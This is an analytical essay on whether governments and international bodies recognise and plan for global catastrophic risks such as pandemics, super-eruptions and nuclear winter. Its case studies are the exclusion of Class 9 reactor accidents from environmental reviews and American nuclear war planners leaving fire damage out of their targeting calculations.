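# Whether institutions recognise catastrophic risks in their own fields, and who is responsible for harms without precedent

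## What would it mean for an institution to recognise a catastrophic risk as its own?

A global catastrophic risk is a risk of severe harm worldwide. The usual examples are pandemics, nuclear war, very large volcanic eruptions and asteroid impacts. Most of these dangers are familiar to governments. Health ministries prepare for epidemics, grid regulators for blackouts and nuclear agencies for accidents, while treaty bodies police the most dangerous weapons. A global catastrophe differs mainly in size from the emergencies these bodies normally handle, and it is far from clear that a body responsible for ordinary emergencies has considered the extreme ones.

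In *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk* (2025), Lalitha Sundaram and Lara Mani write that institutions "may not even recognise" that something under their authority could reach catastrophic scale. Sundaram and Mani, of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, wrote the review for the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction and the International Science Council, a federation of scientific bodies. They add that it is almost impossible to say with certainty who has a duty to deal with such a catastrophe, because none has happened yet and so there are no data, which leaves smaller disasters as the only guide.

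The claim about recognition is a hypothesis. Sundaram and Mani hedge it with a "may" and cite no study of what officials believe. Even in biosecurity and nuclear weapons, their examples of relatively advanced governance, they find it unclear whether anyone considers scenarios extreme enough to be catastrophic. Testing the claim requires some idea of what counts as catastrophic and what an institution must do to qualify as having recognised the risk.

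### How large is a global catastrophe?

Researchers have not agreed on a definition of catastrophic risk. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković, early users of the term, set the threshold at 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of economic loss. *Global Catastrophic Risks 2016* (Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and colleagues, 2016) raised it to a tenth of the world's population, a figure many others have since used as shorthand. *Climate Endgame* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022) raised it to 25% of the population and added a second condition, the severe disruption of critical systems such as food. Some definitions don't specify a number of deaths. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), a study from the research organisation RAND, refers to incidents that could significantly harm or set back human civilisation on a global scale.

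The 10% figure is hard to picture without some arithmetic. The U.S. Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) gives a projected world population of 8.2 billion for July 2026, so a tenth is 820 million people. Estimates of the deaths from Covid-19 run from 7 million to 20 million. A catastrophe that only just met the threshold would therefore kill roughly 40 to 120 times as many. (Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues (2023), in *Hazards with Escalation Potential*, put the ratio at 100 or more, which holds only for the lower Covid-19 counts.)

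The influenza of 1918 comes closer. Our World in Data's *The Spanish flu* (2020) compares estimates of its death toll with a world population of 1.8 billion: 17.4 million deaths would be about 1% of humanity, 50 million about 2.7%, and 100 million about 5.4%. Even the highest estimate is only a little over half the threshold.

| Event or threshold | Deaths | Share of humanity | Same share of 8.2 billion people |
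|---|---|---|---|
| Covid-19 | 7–20 million | 0.1–0.25% | about the same |
| 1918 influenza, lowest estimate | 17.4 million | about 1% | about 80 million |
| 1918 influenza, highest estimate | 100 million | 5.4% | about 440 million |
| 10% threshold | – | 10% | 820 million |
| 25% threshold | – | 25% | 2.05 billion |

A century later, the lowest and highest estimates of deaths from the 1918 influenza, the deadliest on record, still differ by a factor of nearly six. This matters because smaller disasters are supposed to be the guide to larger ones. *Reviewing the History of Pandemic Influenza* traces how the accepted toll rose from 21.5 million in the 1920s to a possible 100 million in 2002.

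### Why the thresholds are arbitrary

Kemp and colleagues set two thresholds, the deaths of 10% and 25% of humanity. They call both figures "partly arbitrary" and offer them as rules of thumb, and a loss of 10% is not different in kind from a loss of 9%. They chose two because 10% is meant to mark a loss with a historical precedent and 25% a loss without one.

The 25% threshold marks an unprecedented loss, as its inventors intended, only if the Black Death killed a smaller share of the world's population. Sundaram and Mani give estimates that it killed more than half, but ScienceAlert gives about 20%, and a HuffPost article on the 2016 report suggests closer to one person in six. The figure of more than half looks like an estimate for Europe alone, so the lower figures are safer to use, and by those a 25% loss would be unprecedented.

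Modern institutions have no precedent of their own for a catastrophe that kills 10% of humanity. Rhodes, Baum and colleagues (2016) observe in *Resetting the frame* that the present generation has never directly experienced one. The Black Death came centuries before health ministries existed, so no agency has records of its own response to it.

Another weakness of the thresholds, which Stauffer and colleagues report as a standing criticism, is that the 10% definition sets no time limit. Antimicrobial resistance, the ability of microbes to survive the drugs that used to kill them, played a part in an estimated 4.95 million deaths in 2019. At that rate it would take about 165 years to reach 820 million deaths. Without a time limit, almost any steady cause of death would eventually count as a global catastrophe. Kemp and colleagues ask for the loss to fall within "years or decades", which helps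 but is still loose.

An existential risk is even more extreme, a risk of human extinction or irreversible worldwide collapse. Bostrom's original definition was wider, covering anything that would permanently and drastically curtail the potential of intelligent life originating on Earth. The philosopher Toby Ord likewise writes of the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, object that what counts as "potential" depends on the values of whoever is judging. They point out that, under Bostrom's definition, a fair and sustainable society that lasted a billion years without major technical progress would be an existential catastrophe.

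A ministry would face this objection immediately. Its officials can try to estimate deaths, but they cannot estimate lost potential until someone tells them what the future should achieve. The narrower definition, which Sundaram and Mani also adopt, avoids most of this problem, although nobody living through a collapse could be sure it was irreversible.

### Hazard, exposure and vulnerability

Whether a catastrophe follows depends on more than the size of the triggering event. Disaster researchers divide risk into hazard (the thing that can do harm), exposure (the people and assets within its reach) and vulnerability (the conditions that make them easy to harm).

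The hazard from a volcanic eruption of magnitude 7 or greater is the gas it throws high into the atmosphere, where it combines with water to form aerosols, fine droplets that reflect sunlight. Temperatures and rainfall drop around the world, especially in the northern hemisphere, and the effects may last a decade or more. Harvests and the people who depend on them are exposed. How many people go hungry then depends on vulnerability, which includes how much grain is in store, how many countries rely on imports, and whether exporters close their borders. Stauffer and colleagues cite an estimate that 1 billion to 2.9 billion people would lose food in the immediate aftermath. How many of them died would depend on what governments and traders did next.

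A smaller eruption could also do global damage. Mani, Asaf Tzachor and Paul Cole argued in 2021 that a regional disaster could become a worldwide one if the volcano is near a cluster of shipping lanes and submarine cables.

A catastrophic risk is hard to call an institution's "own" when different bodies are responsible for different parts of it. A volcano observatory knows about gas and magma, but grain reserves fall to an agriculture ministry, or perhaps to no one, and shipping routes to private companies. Sundaram and Mani describe governance as proceeding hazard by hazard. Drawing on a 2020 mapping exercise by Luke Kemp and Catherine Rhodes, they argue that governance is much less orderly for the vulnerabilities that turn a hazard into a catastrophe than for the hazards themselves. An agency could therefore understand its hazard thoroughly and still fail to recognise the catastrophic risk,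 because most of what makes it catastrophic lies outside the agency's remit.

### Four things an institution can do

"Recognition" covers at least four separate acts, and a body may perform some of them without the rest.

- It can list the hazard in a register or catalogue.
- It can assess the extreme form, by working out how bad the hazard could get, by what route and with what likelihood.
- It can plan for that form, with money, stocks and procedures to match.
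- It can name who is responsible, meaning a particular body with an obligation to act.

Listing a hazard does not guarantee funding to prepare for it. Volcanic gases appear in the United Nations' catalogue of 302 hazards, and the experts surveyed for Stauffer and colleagues' briefing placed them among the ten most able to escalate into a global catastrophe. The briefing puts the chance of a large-magnitude eruption at one in six per century, and reports that no global fund exists specifically to mitigate or prepare for extreme volcanic risks.

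The one-in-six figure is the chance that a very large eruption occurs this century, so it isn't an assessment of the extreme form either. Sundaram and Mani contrast it with Ord's estimate of 1 in 10,000, which is his guess at the chance that an eruption destroys humanity's long-term potential. Following an earlier article by Mani and the volcanologist Michael Cassidy, they present the gap as a sign that speculative figures can lead people to underrate a danger, but the two figures measure different things. A proper assessment would have to fill in the steps between them, from the eruption to the failed harvests to the deaths, which neither figure describes.

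A body can also have a full legal mandate over a hazard without ever considering how much harm the hazard could cause. The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans the development, stockpiling and use of biological weapons. It applies equally to an attack on a single town and to an engineered pandemic. Sundaram and Mani say that governance here is based on the nature of the hazard, regardless of the scale of the outcome. A diplomat could work on the convention for a whole career, and do the job well, without having to consider the death of a tenth of humanity.

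Asteroids are an encouraging case. Recommendations to the UN General Assembly in 2013 led to the creation of the International Asteroid Warning Network, which tracks threatening objects, and the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group, in which space agencies consider how to deflect them. Both groups have established rules and practical experience. In late 2024, astronomers found that asteroid 2024 YR4 had more than a 1% chance of hitting the Earth, which crossed the warning network's threshold for action. The network shared information with governments and organised further observations, which had ruled out an impact by April 2025. American agencies run regular exercises, and in 2022 NASA's DART mission changed an asteroid's path.

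So states have listed a hazard, assessed it, planned for it and named bodies to deal with it, though no asteroid has killed a tenth of humanity. This counts against a strong version of the claim that nobody can say who is responsible without past cases. But it is limited evidence, because the two groups exist to watch, warn and advise, and neither is obliged to launch a deflection mission. 2024 YR4 was also small, a danger to a city or a region at most. And states can agree on asteroids unusually easily, because astronomers can calculate an orbit years ahead and no state would benefit from an impact.

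### Duty before the harm, blame after it

A duty-bearer is a person, agency, company or state with an obligation to prevent a harm or protect people from it. An organisation can have a prominent role in responding to a harm without being a duty-bearer. Sundaram and Mani conclude that this was true of the World Health Organization in the Covid-19 pandemic. Its Director-General can declare a public health emergency of international concern, the formal alert for a spreading disease, but the temporary recommendations that follow are not binding. In 2020 the organisation passed on information and gave advice, while national governments ran the response, mostly separately.

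An institution with an assigned duty may still do very little to fulfil it. The International Health Regulations are legally binding and set out the capacities each country should have, such as surveillance and laboratories. But no body enforced them, and outside evaluation of a country's preparations was voluntary. Many governments applied the rules in part or ignored them.

Assigning blame is different from recognising a risk, and many existing procedures are better suited to blame. Under the Biological Weapons Convention, a state that suspects a violation can request consultations and then submit a complaint, with evidence, to the UN Security Council. If the Council acted, Sundaram and Mani expect that its response would include identifying and punishing whoever used the weapon. Russia was the first to use the complaint procedure, in 2022, with allegations against Ukraine and the United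 States, but its draft resolution failed, largely for lack of evidence. The convention is weaker on prevention. It bans biological weapons, but it has a very small budget and no system for verifying that states comply.

An institution can have a duty to prevent a harm that has never happened, whatever the moral or legal basis of that duty, but nobody can assign blame without an event, a cause and a culprit. States took on such a duty when they banned biological weapons, before any global attack had occurred. Blame is also of little use for the largest harms, because extinction would leave nobody to hold an inquiry, and courts might not be functioning after the loss of 820 million people.

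Records of past disasters can show whom societies have held responsible, but there are no modern records of a global catastrophe. Sundaram and Mani are therefore right that the duty-bearers are almost impossible to name from precedent. They are too pessimistic about who ought to act beforehand, because governments can decide that. Sundaram and Mani find that the job currently falls largely to the state, through national plans for pandemics and for the failure of infrastructure such as power grids. If governments have recognised the extreme form of these hazards, their national risk assessments are the obvious place to look for evidence of it.

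## Do official risk assessments include catastrophes on a global scale?

A government needs a list of hazards to start assessing its risks. The UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR) and the International Science Council (ISC) publish one, which the Maldives, for example, used to prepare its disaster strategy for 2024–2030. Governments can more easily overlook a hazard that is missing from this list.

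A working group began compiling the list of 302 hazards in 2019 to support the Sendai Framework, the UN agreement on disaster risk for 2015 to 2030. According to UNDRR and ISC's *Update of the UNDRR-ISC Hazard Information Profiles* (2025), each hazard had to be capable of affecting a community, measurable in space and time, and something people could act on both beforehand and afterwards. The group left out hazards that combine or set one another off, as well as the underlying drivers of disaster, such as climate change.

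These rules are sensible for a catalogue, but they don't suit the largest risks. A global catastrophe would probably be a series of events, such as a war whose smoke ruins harvests and causes a famine. The catalogue can list every event in the series even if no one has assessed the series as a whole.

### Which of the 302 hazards could escalate?

Stauffer and colleagues put this question to experts in groups linked to UNDRR, and used 254 of the responses for their 2023 briefing. The ten hazards on which the experts agreed most were:

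- volcanic gases and aerosols
- deadly pandemics
- antimicrobial resistance
- harmful algal blooms
- nuclear weapons and nuclear winter
- radiation
- the disruption of infrastructure
- hazards from the "internet of things", the billions of devices and machines connected to the internet
- international armed conflict
- environmental damage from conflict

Respondents also pointed out that the catalogue omits climate change and artificial intelligence. The working group had deliberately excluded climate change as a driver of other hazards. Stauffer and colleagues suggest that both may be missing because they cover many hazards or are still emerging.

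Each hazard's score was the percentage of experts who said it could escalate, among those who answered yes or no. International armed conflict scored 100%, with 26 saying yes and none saying no. Flash floods scored only 49%, even though more experts said yes (38), because another 39 said no.

Stauffer and colleagues dropped any hazard with fewer than five responses, which is a low threshold. Even if 45% of all the relevant experts disagreed about a hazard, five picked at random would be unanimous about one time in twenty. Twenty-six unanimous answers are much stronger evidence, because they would be that likely only if about 11% of the experts disagreed. The respondents also weren't a random sample, since they belonged to the networks of one UN office and had chosen to reply.

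A bigger problem is that the experts seem to have understood "escalation" in different ways. It seems unlikely that 38 of them pictured flash floods killing 820 million people when they said yes. The ten, which are in no order of importance, include both algal blooms and nuclear winter. The briefing's account of algal blooms describes poisoned shellfish, dead fish and losses to fish farms, whereas for nuclear winter it cites an estimate of up to 5 billion deaths from hunger. The ten don't include asteroid or comet impacts, although a large impact has one of the clearest physical routes to a global catastrophe. A yes-or-no question also couldn't show how likely or how large the experts thought the worst outcome was.

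The survey is still useful evidence that people in the field recognise these risks, since specialists close to the UN's own disaster office were willing to say that familiar hazards could become global catastrophes. The survey did not ask whether their institutions plan for such catastrophes. The briefing is not independent support for the 2025 review, because Sundaram and Mani were among its authors.

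### Did the revised list fill the gaps?

Official risk assessments only partly include catastrophes on a global scale. The draft of the revised hazard list had 282 hazards, and the final version, in UNDRR's *Hazard definition and classification review* (2025), has 281. Much of the revision was tidying, such as merging four tsunami entries, one for each cause, into one. UNDRR and ISC do not list the addition of climate change or artificial intelligence among the key updates, though individual entries may touch on either.

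A more promising change is that each hazard's entry now has a section on which other hazards can trigger it and which it can trigger. For example, a tropical storm can cause a landslide and flood the sewers, and the flooding may then cause a cholera outbreak. UNDRR and ISC admit that their treatment is "highly simplified". It doesn't cover unrelated hazards that strike together, or the exposure and vulnerability that determine how many people suffer. Planners can now follow a chain of hazards from one entry to the next, but the entries don't estimate how much harm the chain would cause.

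### What international law covers

A list creates no obligations, so treaties and international organisations may be a better test. *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance* (Rhodes and Kemp, 2024) maps them for eight hazards, and Sundaram and Mani rely on this mapping. Its text dates from 2019, before Covid-19, and its account of artificial intelligence is too old to use.

For each hazard, Rhodes and Kemp collected the main treaties and organisations, and the expert networks and campaign groups that do much of the work where states do little. They summarised what these arrangements cover, where the gaps are and what needs attention. The ratings are their own qualitative judgements, and other researchers could reasonably disagree with some of them.

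| Hazard | Better covered | Weak or missing |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Limits on arsenals, testing and the spread of weapons | Preparation for the effects of a large war |
| Pandemics, biological and chemical weapons | Bans, disease surveillance, laboratory safety | Checks on biological weapons; national capacity to contain outbreaks |
| Climate change | Science, emissions, adaptation | Tipping points and catastrophic warming |
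| Asteroid impact | Detection, warning, research on deflection | Preparation for an impact that nobody prevents |
| Very large eruptions | Monitoring and shared research | Any global body with a mandate; common alert levels |
| Solar geoengineering (reflecting sunlight to cool the planet) | Non-binding decisions | Binding rules on research or use |
| Unknown risks | Some surveillance that might detect them | A system for identifying them |

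International law on climate change is extensive but makes little provision for extreme outcomes. States have a framework convention, the Paris Agreement, a scientific panel and a dedicated fund. Yet Rhodes and Kemp found no mechanism for responding rapidly to an approaching tipping point or for recovering from an unforeseen climate catastrophe. Negotiators had concentrated on average outcomes and neglected unlikely but extreme ones.

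For nuclear war, asteroids and eruptions, the gap is in nearly the same place. Soot, dust or volcanic aerosols would block sunlight and ruin harvests, so the survivors would need much the same help in all three cases. But the specialised bodies deal mainly with the event itself, and leave most of the aftermath to the general system for disasters. At the UN that means chiefly UNDRR and the Sendai Framework, which in Rhodes and Kemp's judgement concentrate on natural hazards below the catastrophic scale. In effect, each specialised body relies on a general one that isn't preparing for the job. (The wording of the Sendai Framework is wider than this, since it covers man-made, technological and biological hazards too. The criticism applies to how governments and the UN have used it.)

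Rhodes and Kemp also found that UNESCO, the UN's scientific and cultural organisation, had recognised an extreme hazard but apparently done nothing more. The overview of its programme on geological hazards mentions super-eruptions, the largest volcanic eruptions, as a possible threat to humankind, but Rhodes and Kemp could find no work on them in the programme. Ignorance of the danger can't explain this, at least in UNESCO's case. Rhodes and Kemp put the frequency of super-eruptions at about one in 17,000 years, compared with one in several hundred thousand for a globally catastrophic asteroid, yet the international arrangements for asteroids are much better.

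### What makes a hazard spread

Rhodes and Kemp also mapped the governance of what they call drivers and vulnerabilities, the conditions that help a hazard become a catastrophe. A single condition can make several hazards worse, so it needs its own policies. They examined inequality and ecological collapse because researchers have linked both to the fall of past civilisations.

They found no international governance aimed explicitly at inequality of income or wealth. The closest is one of the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, which isn't binding. The environment has the opposite problem, with some 1,300 multilateral agreements. Some work well. The reprint of their chapter in *An Anthology of Global Risk* attributes the success of the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, to its enforcement and its limits on trade with countries outside the treaty. But no overarching treaty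 governs fresh water, or the nitrogen and phosphorus that run off farmland, and there is little or no governance of how damage to one natural system affects another.

Their choice of drivers is open to question, since it leaves out grain stocks and food exports, which are important after a large eruption. Evidence from ancient societies may also be a poor guide to a world economy. Even so, much of what spreads a disaster is outside the responsible agency's control. Sundaram and Mani note that during Covid-19 some airlines stopped flying to certain countries on their own initiative, which restricted travel as effectively as a government order.

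### Rules that depend on the kind of event

The Biological Weapons Convention applies to attacks of any size because it prohibits uses of biology according to their purpose. Rhodes and Kemp explain that it bans all but peaceful uses, and its members have repeatedly said that the ban covers new scientific techniques.

A weapons ban benefits from ignoring scale, because a treaty that prohibited only weapons able to kill a tenth of humanity would permit all the others, and governments would argue about which weapons qualified. But preparations for an attack have to take scale into account, since a clinic that could cope with 50 patients could not cope with 50 million. The convention requires its members to help one another after a violation, but Sundaram and Mani describe the provision as extremely general. There is a framework for coordinating the many agencies involved, but it is informal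 and non-binding. Sundaram and Mani expect that health bodies would handle a deliberate pandemic much as they would a natural one.

The convention has also lacked the staff to study extreme cases. In 2019 its support unit had three people, while the organisation that oversees the separate ban on chemical weapons had about 500 and an annual budget of around €70 million.

The World Health Organization's (WHO) main alarm, the public health emergency of international concern, also depends on the type of event. Sundaram and Mani quote the conditions: an extraordinary event, a risk to other states through the spread of disease, and a possible need for a coordinated international response. When a government decides whether to notify the WHO of an outbreak, it considers factors such as how unusual and serious the event is, how far it might spread, and its effect on travel and trade. The Director-General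 then hears from a committee of experts and decides whether to declare an emergency.

The declaration is meant to give early warning, so an outbreak can meet these conditions long before anyone knows how many people it will kill. It therefore gives little idea of scale. The WHO declared an emergency over the Ebola outbreak in West Africa, which killed more than 11,000 people between 2014 and 2016, and over Covid-19, which killed at least 600 times as many. Critics had complained that the process was too "all or nothing". Amendments agreed in 2024 added a higher level, the "pandemic emergency", for a disease that spreads widely and threatens to overwhelm health systems. This takes some account of size, but a disease could qualify while remaining far below the 10% threshold.

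Governments may ignore the recommendations that follow a declaration, which helps to explain why Sundaram and Mani say that the WHO was not considered a duty-bearer in the Covid-19 pandemic. The WHO does have duties to assess outbreaks and warn the world about them, and it should answer for doing so badly or late. But a duty to warn people is much narrower than a duty to protect them, which fell to governments in the pandemic. Governments' plans for protecting people belong in national assessments.

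### National risk registers

A risk register is a government's list of the emergencies it thinks it may face, usually with an estimate of how likely and damaging each would be. *Anticipatory Governance for Preventing and Mitigating Catastrophic and Existential Risks* (Boyd and Wilson, 2021) compares New Zealand's arrangements with Britain's as they stood in 2021.

New Zealand had a non-public risk register that apparently contained 42 risks, including natural and biological hazards, technological failures, malicious attacks and economic crises. It was also said to include "maximum credible" threats, which seems like an attempt to consider extreme cases, but outsiders couldn't check how extreme they were. The country's published 2019 disaster strategy did not mention global catastrophic or existential risks and dealt mostly with natural hazards such as earthquakes and tsunamis.

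Britain published a risk register that included a nuclear attack but not a nuclear winter, and mentioned artificial intelligence once, in passing. Officials had clearly recognised the danger of a nuclear attack and considered its effects on Britain, but the published register left out the global famine that could follow, which might kill far more people than the explosions.

| | New Zealand, 2021 | Britain, 2021 |
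|---|---|---|
| Could the public read the register? | No | Yes, though it was incomplete |
| Most extreme events | Reportedly "maximum credible" threats | Included a nuclear attack |
| Known omissions | No mention of global catastrophic risks in the published strategy | Nuclear winter; almost nothing on artificial intelligence |

The United States has gone further than either, with a 2022 law that requires an assessment of global catastrophic risks.

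Boyd and Wilson argue that registers may leave out "almost all the risk", because a few very rare events could account for most of the expected deaths. Suppose one hazard has a 1 in 100 chance each year of killing 1,000 people, and another has a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing 820 million. The first would kill 10 people a year on average and the second 8,200, so a register that left out the second as too unlikely would miss nearly all the expected deaths. However, nobody can measure a chance of 1 in 100,000 for something that has never happened, and if the true figure were a thousand times smaller, the first hazard would have more expected deaths. The argument is therefore a poor basis for ranking such hazards precisely, though it is still a good reason to investigate them.

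A national risk register covers harm to one country, so a volcanic winter that began on the other side of the world could appear in it only as a shortage of imports, if at all. The shortage is still worth assessing, because New Zealand, for example, can't prevent an eruption in Indonesia but can work out how it would manage without imported fuel or medicines.

### Might the plans be secret?

A gap in a public risk register can't establish that officials have never considered the danger, because the classified version may be much fuller. Governments have good reasons to keep some assessments secret. Boyd and Wilson accept that some details should not be published, because they could reveal weaknesses to an enemy, encourage harmful investments or damage relations with other countries.

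Secrecy best explains why official risk assessments might omit deliberate attacks, since a detailed account of how an engineered disease could defeat a country's defences would be useful to an attacker. It is a weak explanation for the absence of natural catastrophes, such as volcanic eruptions and asteroid impacts, because they involve no attacker who could exploit a published plan.

Secrecy also makes it impossible to check a government's foresight. After the 2019 attacks on two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand released part of its terrorism assessment at the media's request. The assessment rated the threat as "very high", but that rating was made after the attacks, and Boyd and Wilson could not establish what it had been before. In 2021, Peter Gluckman, a former chief science adviser to the New Zealand government, and Anne Bardsley called for an outside review of the whole register,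 which would allow some scrutiny without full publication.

Covid-19 is a partial test of whether governments have better plans than they disclose, because a government with such plans would have had every reason to use them. According to Boyd and Wilson, New Zealand's pandemic preparations had concentrated on influenza, and decision-makers had not considered the measures that eventually worked best, closing the border and managed quarantine. This is one case, and the pandemic was far smaller than a global catastrophe, but it gives little support to the idea that more imaginative plans existed.

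Secret plans would in any case be of limited use in the largest emergencies, because the people who had to carry them out could hardly prepare for a plan they had never seen. After a volcanic winter, for example, farmers would have to change their crops, and food companies, ports and local councils would have to ration and distribute the remaining food.

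## Why do agencies leave the worst outcomes out of their plans?

An agency may leave a catastrophe out of its plans because nobody there has thought of it, or it may do so despite warnings. American reactor regulators, American nuclear war planners and the owners of the Fukushima Daiichi power station had all seen warnings of something much worse than they allowed for, and they still left it out. They did so in different ways, which affects what might persuade other agencies to do better.

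### Class 9 accidents

The National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 requires American agencies to assess the environmental effects of major projects before approving them. In December 1971 the Atomic Energy Commission, which then both promoted and regulated nuclear power, proposed sorting nuclear power station accidents into nine classes by severity to decide which ones to assess. Under the proposal, licence applicants could ignore the trivial accidents in Class 1 but had to analyse Classes 2 to 8. Class 8 covered the design basis, the events that a plant must by rule be built to withstand. Class 9 was for anything worse, such as successive failures that melted the reactor core.

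Applicants could ignore Class 9 as well. The Atomic Energy Commission accepted that the consequences could be severe, but considered the probability so small that "it is not necessary to discuss such events". The wording appears in Chilk (1980), *Staff Requirements*, a memorandum by the secretary of the body that took over as regulator.

In principle, a small enough probability can offset a terrible consequence. But the Commission never supplied the probability of Class 9 accidents, and critics pointed out at the time that it had published no analysis showing they were rare enough to leave out. The proposal also never became a final rule, so the staff followed a draft for more than eight years.

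According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Item A-33*, the resulting environmental statements typically covered accidents in a two-page narrative explaining why the risks were low and a one-page table of consequences that left out Class 9 accidents. The Environmental Protection Agency and the Department of the Interior asked for numerical estimates of the worst accidents. The Environmental Protection Agency then agreed to wait for a large study of reactor risk already under way.

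That study, published in draft in 1974 and in full in 1975, was the first detailed attempt to calculate the risk of a core melt. It found that Class 9 accidents dominated the total risk, which meant the environmental reviews had been leaving out most of it. The regulators started citing the study in their reviews but kept leaving those accidents out. In 1978 a review group reported that it couldn't tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, and that the margins of error were greatly understated. This was awkward for both sides, but more so for the regulators, because their whole case for leaving out Class 9 accidents was that they knew the probability was tiny.

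The staff had also made exceptions. When a company applied to build floating nuclear power plants, the staff examined a core melt because the molten fuel could fall into the water, although they did not think a melt was any more likely than on land. Discussing a melt for floating plants but not for plants on land is hard to reconcile with a rule based on probability.

On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. In May 1980 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew the 1971 scheme and told its staff to consider both the probability and the consequences of core melts. The majority added that they expected the new reviews to reach much the same conclusions as the old ones. Two of the five commissioners, Victor Gilinsky and Peter Bradford, objected that stating this expectation was "absolutely inconsistent" with an even-handed reappraisal. Gus Speth, who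 chaired the White House's environmental council, agreed and wrote that the Commission was prejudging analyses its staff had not yet done.

In July 2026, the Commission proposed to narrow its environmental reviews again. The Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *NRC Proposed Rule Narrowing NEPA Requirements* (2026) reports that the reviews would concentrate on radiological effects. A core melt has radiological effects, so the proposal doesn't obviously bring back the old exclusion. The California Attorney General and several other state attorneys general still object that the reviews would become less thorough.

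### Blast without fire

A nuclear explosion destroys buildings by blast and by fire. For decades, American nuclear war planners calculated only the blast damage. Lynn Eden, a historian of nuclear weapons at Stanford University, asked why in her book *Whole World on Fire* (2004).

Blast damage is easier to calculate than fire damage. The explosion sends out a wave of high pressure, and engineers can estimate how much pressure will crush a given type of building. By the early 1950s, air force intelligence analysts were rating targets with "vulnerability numbers" that let them predict blast damage quite accurately, according to *It Is Certain There Will be Many Firestorms*, a collection of declassified documents (Burr, 2004). The explosion also gives off a flash of heat, which ignites paper, wood and furnishings over a wide area almost simultaneously. The separate fires can then merge into a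 firestorm, or mass fire. In Eden's example, a 300-kiloton weapon exploding above the Pentagon would set 40 to 65 square miles alight within tens of minutes.

Lynn Eden estimates that a firestorm would extend two to five times farther than the blast damage, according to *Lynn Eden's book offers hot lessons from Cold War*, a notice from FSI, her institute at Stanford. That would mean roughly 4 to 25 times the area. The planners had heard about the fires from people they could hardly dismiss as outsiders.

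| Date | Who | What they said or did about fire |
|---|---|---|
| 1952 | Analysts at RAND, the air force's research arm | Expected a firestorm up to four miles from a five-megaton explosion |
| 1960 | The defence secretary, the head of the navy and the president's science adviser | Objected that the first unified war plan counted only blast |
| 1961 | The joint staff that chose the targets | Replied that firestorms "may or may not occur" |
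| 1983 | The physicists Harold Brode and Richard Small | Argued that planners could predict fire about as reliably as blast |
| Early 1990s | The staff's deputy director, Vice-Admiral Michael Colley | Cancelled further research |

Eden argues that organisations get good at solving the problems they started with. The American air force had entered the Second World War with a doctrine of precision bombing. It meant to destroy particular factories, so it needed to know what explosives did to particular buildings, and it recruited people who could work that out. After the war, surveyors went to Hiroshima and Nagasaki to measure blast damage, and some complained in their reports that fire had interfered with their work. Before a 1953 test in Nevada, the testers made a wooden house highly fire-resistant so that they could watch the blast knock it down. Each round of work improved the knowledge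 of blast and made blast seem the natural thing to calculate, so fire damage could be left out without anyone deciding to conceal it.

In *Response to My Critics* (2006), Eden considers two other motives: that the planners found fire too horrible to contemplate, and that they feared the public would. She found little sign of either in the records. She also did not find that presidents had guided the details of the calculations, which the military worked out largely by itself.

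The physicist Zimmerman (2005), in a review with the same title as Eden's book, *Whole World on Fire*, argues for a simpler explanation, that nobody had a reliable way to calculate mass fires until the 1980s. *The Effects of Nuclear War*, a 1979 study for Congress available online from the Atomic Archive, supports this. It concluded that researchers had studied mass fires intensely but still had "no basis for estimating" how probable they were. Zimmerman also accuses Eden of mistaking ordinary government inertia for a conspiracy, but Eden's argument about routines doesn't require one.

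Zimmerman also weakens his own defence by pointing out that the physicist Hans Bethe had explained in 1950, before anyone had designed a working hydrogen bomb, that the largest weapons would do most of their damage by fire. So experts knew that fire was important 30 years before they had a method for calculating its effects. Brode (2005), in *Book Review on Fire*, replied that early targeting might have looked different if researchers had put the same effort into fire as into blast. Brode is hardly neutral, since Eden relies on his work, but he had spent decades studying blast because his sponsors wanted him to. The lack of a method for calculating fire damage was partly a result of the routine that Eden describes.

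By the 1990s a method existed, but the staff still turned it down. Colley doubted that fire was predictable and saw no need to measure it anyway, because "fire is gravy". This was sensibly cautious for a man whose job was to be sure of destroying targets. If he counted only the damage he could rely on, any fire would be a bonus. But it would be reckless for an official to use the same figures to estimate how many people a war would kill, because the estimate would be far too low.

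*U.S. Planning for Pandemics and Large-Scale Nuclear War* (Eden, 2020) describes how nuclear war planners work towards a "damage expectancy", such as destroying 90 of every 100 targets of some type. Their formulas leave out civilian deaths because killing civilians is not an aim of the plan. The planners can withhold attacks on some cities, but they don't count the people in the others.

Eden admits that she used her own judgement in treating the science as settled, because she found Brode and the physicist Theodore Postol more convincing than their opponents. She could be wrong about how predictable fire is. But by leaving fire damage out, the planners in effect estimated it at zero, which hardly anyone in the dispute believed was right.

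### From firestorms to nuclear winter

Burning cities could also kill people thousands of miles away by causing a nuclear winter, which scientists first described in the 1980s. *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a National Academies study that the US Congress ordered, describes how this could happen. The explosions start fires, and the hot air carries soot upwards. Soot in the lower atmosphere washes out fairly quickly, but in the stratosphere, above the weather, it can stay for years. The resulting cooling and loss of rain reduce what farmers can grow.

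The committee found large uncertainties at every step, and they accumulate. Some of the worst are about fire, because researchers know little about how much fuel a modern city contains, how rubble burns, or whether blast would put out more fires than it started. They also know little about how people, markets and governments would react. The committee did no modelling of its own and gave no death toll for any of its four scenarios, which range from a single explosion to a war with 2,000 warheads. Its terms of reference left out radioactive fallout.

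The planners were right that fire is difficult to assess. But 65 years after senior officials first complained that it was left out, nobody can say with confidence whether a nuclear war would starve countries that took no part in it, partly because of the decision to stop studying fire. According to Ross's *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (2025), the Defense Department's own assessments have covered only "prompt military effects" such as blast and local fallout.

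Ross finds that scientists at universities and civilian agencies mostly expect severe cooling, whereas those at the laboratories that design American weapons mostly doubt it. He thinks the institutions' interests have shaped these judgements. They may have, but either group could still be right. Both largely accept that a great deal of soot in the stratosphere would cool the planet. They disagree about how much soot would get there, and more research on urban fires could bring their estimates closer together.

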